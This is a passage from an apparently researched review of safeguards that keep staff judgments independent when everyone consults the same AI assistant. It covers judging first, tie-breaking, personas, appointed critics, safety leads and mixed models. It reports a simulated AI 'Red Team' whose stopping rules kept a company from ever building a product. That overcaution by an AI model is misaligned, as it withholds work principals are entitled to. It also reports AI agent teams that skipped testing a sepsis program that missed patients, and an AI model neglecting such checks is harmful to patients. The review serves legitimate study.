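A company can also ask people to form their own view before they see the assistant's. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether order matters. They had 278 people rate four products after reading customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews. Whichever source came first tended to anchor people's opinions. The AI summary had more influence when people saw it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence either way. Participants often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them, so a company can't rely on its staff to notice this influence.

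People can also produce more ideas when they start without the assistant. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for arguments to support a health claim. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half first had to write at least three arguments themselves. The second group produced more arguments, and theirs were less like GPT-4's. The design partly explains this, since they had to write three without it. They also took longer, 711 seconds on average compared with 575.

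Whether it helps to start without AI depends on how much time people have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and asked for an essay defending a decision. With 30 minutes, people who started without AI wrote better essays and remembered the documents better than those who had it from the start. With only 10 minutes, people who had AI from the start wrote the better essays. A rule that everyone must judge before consulting AI could therefore do harm in an understaffed agency where reviewers are always short of time.

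The benefit also did not appear in a randomized trial with doctors. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 physicians diagnose written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups did better than the 75% that doctors scored before they consulted the AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better than those who gave their own first.

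One reason may be that the AI was no longer giving an independent opinion. Doctors who made their own judgment first then pasted their answers into the chat, although the AI had instructions to analyze the case by itself before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI hadn't seen a doctor's answers, its list included all three of another doctor's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. An engineer who wants a second opinion on the 40°C limit should therefore write down a view first but not include it when asking the AI.

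People who form a judgment before seeing an AI's advice may also ignore good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), people reading X-rays were at less risk of anchoring on the AI if they made a provisional diagnosis first, but they then rarely changed it when the AI disagreed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes earlier studies in which experts who judged first similarly made less use of AI advice, even when the AI was more accurate than they were. Judging first preserves differences in people's judgments, including their mistakes, so somebody still has to settle the disagreements.

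### Sending disagreements to a second person

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a way to settle them. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. If people are right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability

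ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right, and where only the AI is right.

Suppose an engineer catches 80% of flaws and the assistant catches 95%. The procedure catches 94.4% and needs a second engineer for 23% of the flaws. An engineer who adopts the assistant's verdict half the time catches 87.5%. For a relief valve, the company might prefer to stop the document whenever the engineer and the assistant disagree. It would miss only the 1% of flaws that both overlook, but it would get more false alarms.

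Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to more than 41,000 existing human judgments from 10 datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons, all from a dataset on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time.

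The procedure is weak in the situation that matters most for shared errors, when the AI is wrong. In those cases, it was about 12 points less accurate than people who had seen the AI's advice. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, probably because the cases that misled the AI were also hard for people. The procedure performed better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

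People in these datasets also resisted the AI more than Shaw and Nave's participants did. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. Most of these systems gave only a prediction, which may be easier to dismiss than a chatbot's fluent explanation. The results were also calculated from past judgments, so they don't show how staff would behave if they knew a colleague would break the tie.

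### Giving the model different starting points

A company can also try to get more varied answers from the assistant itself. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) compared 99 people with 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o, each producing ten ideas for fitness products. They sorted the ideas by type of fitness, the need the product met and its form, such as an app or a piece of clothing. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of these features, while GPT-4o's covered 89.

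Deng and colleagues found two causes. The first is that people start with different knowledge, while every session of a model draws on the same pool. The second is fixation, in which early ideas narrow later ones, and it affects both people and models.

The first method tested was telling each session to answer as a particular person. Ordinary personas drawn at random from a large dataset, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, raised the number of combinations to 208, the same as for people. Personas of famous fitness entrepreneurs raised it only to 164. But ordinary personas made fixation worse. Each further idea in a session added 0.88 new categories on average, down from 1.02 without a persona, because the model kept returning to the persona's concerns.

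The second remedy was to have the model list ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and then write out the ideas. This raised the number of new categories per idea to 1.35, or 1.07 when combined with ordinary personas. Using both remedies together produced the most variety overall, covering 240 combinations in 83 sessions, compared with 196 for 83 people. The same procedure did not make people's ideas more varied.

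Newer models may need such help more. The first ideas from groups of ten people covered about 14 categories, compared with 9 for ten sessions of GPT-4o and 4 for ten sessions of GPT-5.6. Prompts also have limits. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 25 prompts, most of which were based on human creativity methods such as brainstorming. Simple prompts could make ideas more original, but the models' outputs remained similar.

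These remedies make an assistant more useful for brainstorming, although Deng and colleagues did not measure whether the ideas were good. The remedies are less promising for catching mistakes. A model told to answer as a retired plant inspector may raise different concerns, but it lacks an inspector's memories, such as how hot a tank got one August.

### Appointing a critic

Some organizations appoint a person or team to argue against every proposal. *Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026) included such a critic, called a Red Team, in simulated companies staffed entirely by AI. In each of nine periods between 1990 and 2040, departments proposed strategies, the Red Team argued against them, a chief executive chose one, and a judge scored the choice.

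In one of four runs, the Red Team set numerical conditions for stopping each project, such as fewer than three of ten managers confirming a problem, and the board adopted them each time. The company spent fifty simulated years running small trials and never built a product. It also got the highest average score for the historical periods, because the scoring rewarded caution and did not measure whether the company had missed opportunities.

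The study is too weak to establish that the critic caused this. There were only four runs, with different models and arrangements, and none without a Red Team for comparison. The same model played both the staff and the judge in each run, and the models in the three later runs had probably seen records of the first. The study does illustrate a plausible danger that a critic who is held responsible only for bad projects has no reason to let a good one through.

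It also shows how an organization can have a good idea and not use it. In the first run's 1996 period, a department proposed ranking web pages by what users clicked on. The board kept the idea as research, then dropped it, and the company built a system for exchanging business documents instead.

Ghosh cites a 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk as evidence of a similar trade-off in human groups, where a devil's advocate improves scrutiny but slows decisions. The critic's sincerity seems to matter too. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that someone who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than someone playing devil's advocate. Appointing a critic is therefore a poor replacement for the engineer who doubted the 40°C limit before asking the assistant, especially if the critic asks the same assistant for objections.

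### Making someone responsible

A team that could find a mistake may not look for it, because each member assumes someone else will. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and John Darley and Bibb Latané studied it in 1968 among bystanders to emergencies. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in teams of AI agents.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but they could not meet both. In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's.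 With two older models, the gaps were about 1 and 5 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many ways to close the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two models.

Naming one coding agent as safety lead worked better, though unevenly. The lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any file, whoever wrote it. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. This usually brought teams close to the single agent's level of safety, both on this task and on building a news recommender. An independent ethics lead also helped teams that wrote consulting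 proposals.

On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The link between the behaviors and the gap was much weaker for the news recommender. A Claude model identified the behaviors in the agents' records and may have made mistakes.

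All agents in a team ran on the same model, so the safety lead had no special knowledge and added no diversity of belief. The team became better at correcting errors because one member had to check the whole result and could act on what it found. Such a role could help organizations that can't avoid a shared assistant, but only with errors that a proper check would reveal. Appointing a lead would not have helped if the lead had believed, like everyone else, that the program needed no test.

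The study used only Claude models, and human engineers may respond differently. But the chemical company's document has the same weakness, since each of the five signers can use the other four signatures as an excuse not to check the design carefully. The company could name one engineer who must test the assumptions behind the whole design and has the authority to stop it. That engineer would need time for the job, and the company would have to accept some delays and higher costs.

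### Mixing models and adding friction

A company could also give its reviewers assistants from different developers. Most tests of mixed models compare or combine the models' own answers, so they don't show what happens when colleagues consult different models. The earlier example of five engineers gives some idea, if we assume that each assistant misses 5% of flaws and that the two assistants' errors have a correlation of 0.42, the average Hossain and colleagues found for leading models from different companies.

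| Who uses which assistant | All five miss together |
|---|---|
| All five use the same one | 0.39% |
| Three use one and two use another | 0.18% |
| Four use the same one and one uses none | 0.13% |
| Three use the same one and two use none | 0.047% |

Adding a second model cuts the panel's misses by more than half, but having one engineer work without AI cuts them slightly more. That engineer's own miss rate, however, rises from 12.5% to 20% of flaws. The advantage would shrink if unaided engineers tended to miss the same flaws as each other or as the assistant.

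Deliberate friction means making an assistant slightly harder to use so that people think first. *From Evidence to Decision* describes designs that show a recommendation only on request or after the user has decided. The experiments on judging first in effect test the second design. Liu, Denrell and colleagues would require evidence of independent effort, but this is still only a proposal.

Organizations can also reward accuracy. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could get AI advice almost never withheld judgment, although the advice was usually wrong. When they earned money for accuracy, they asked for advice less, gave more accurate answers and withheld judgment somewhat more often, though still far less than people without AI. An organization could encourage reviewers to admit uncertainty by letting them answer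 "I can't tell" instead of approving or rejecting, and by not treating that answer as a failure to do the job.

### How the safeguards compare

| Safeguard | What it preserves or adds | Tested on | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely connected groups | Differences in beliefs | Simulated people | Slower learning, duplicated work |
| Judging before consulting | Varied ideas and independent errors | People | Time, good advice ignored |
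| Second person breaks ties | Independent errors, until the final decision | Past judgments by people and AI | More staff time, worse when the AI is wrong |
| Ordinary personas and revised titles | Varied ideas | AI models | No new knowledge |
| Appointed critic | Objections, though not sincere ones | People and simulated AI companies | Slow or overcautious decisions |
| Safety lead and safety document | Checking and repair, with no added diversity | AI agents | Higher costs, reliance on one member |
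| Different models for different staff | Partly independent errors | AI models, but not staff who use them | Some models may be less accurate |
| Evidence of effort before AI use | Possibly independent beliefs | Not yet tested | Time, less use of good advice |

None of these studies followed an organization for months to see whether its members continued to hold different beliefs from one another or whether it caught more of its mistakes. Some of the safeguards may work against each other. If the five engineers write down their views before consulting the assistant but know that a safety lead will check everything, they may put less thought into what they write.
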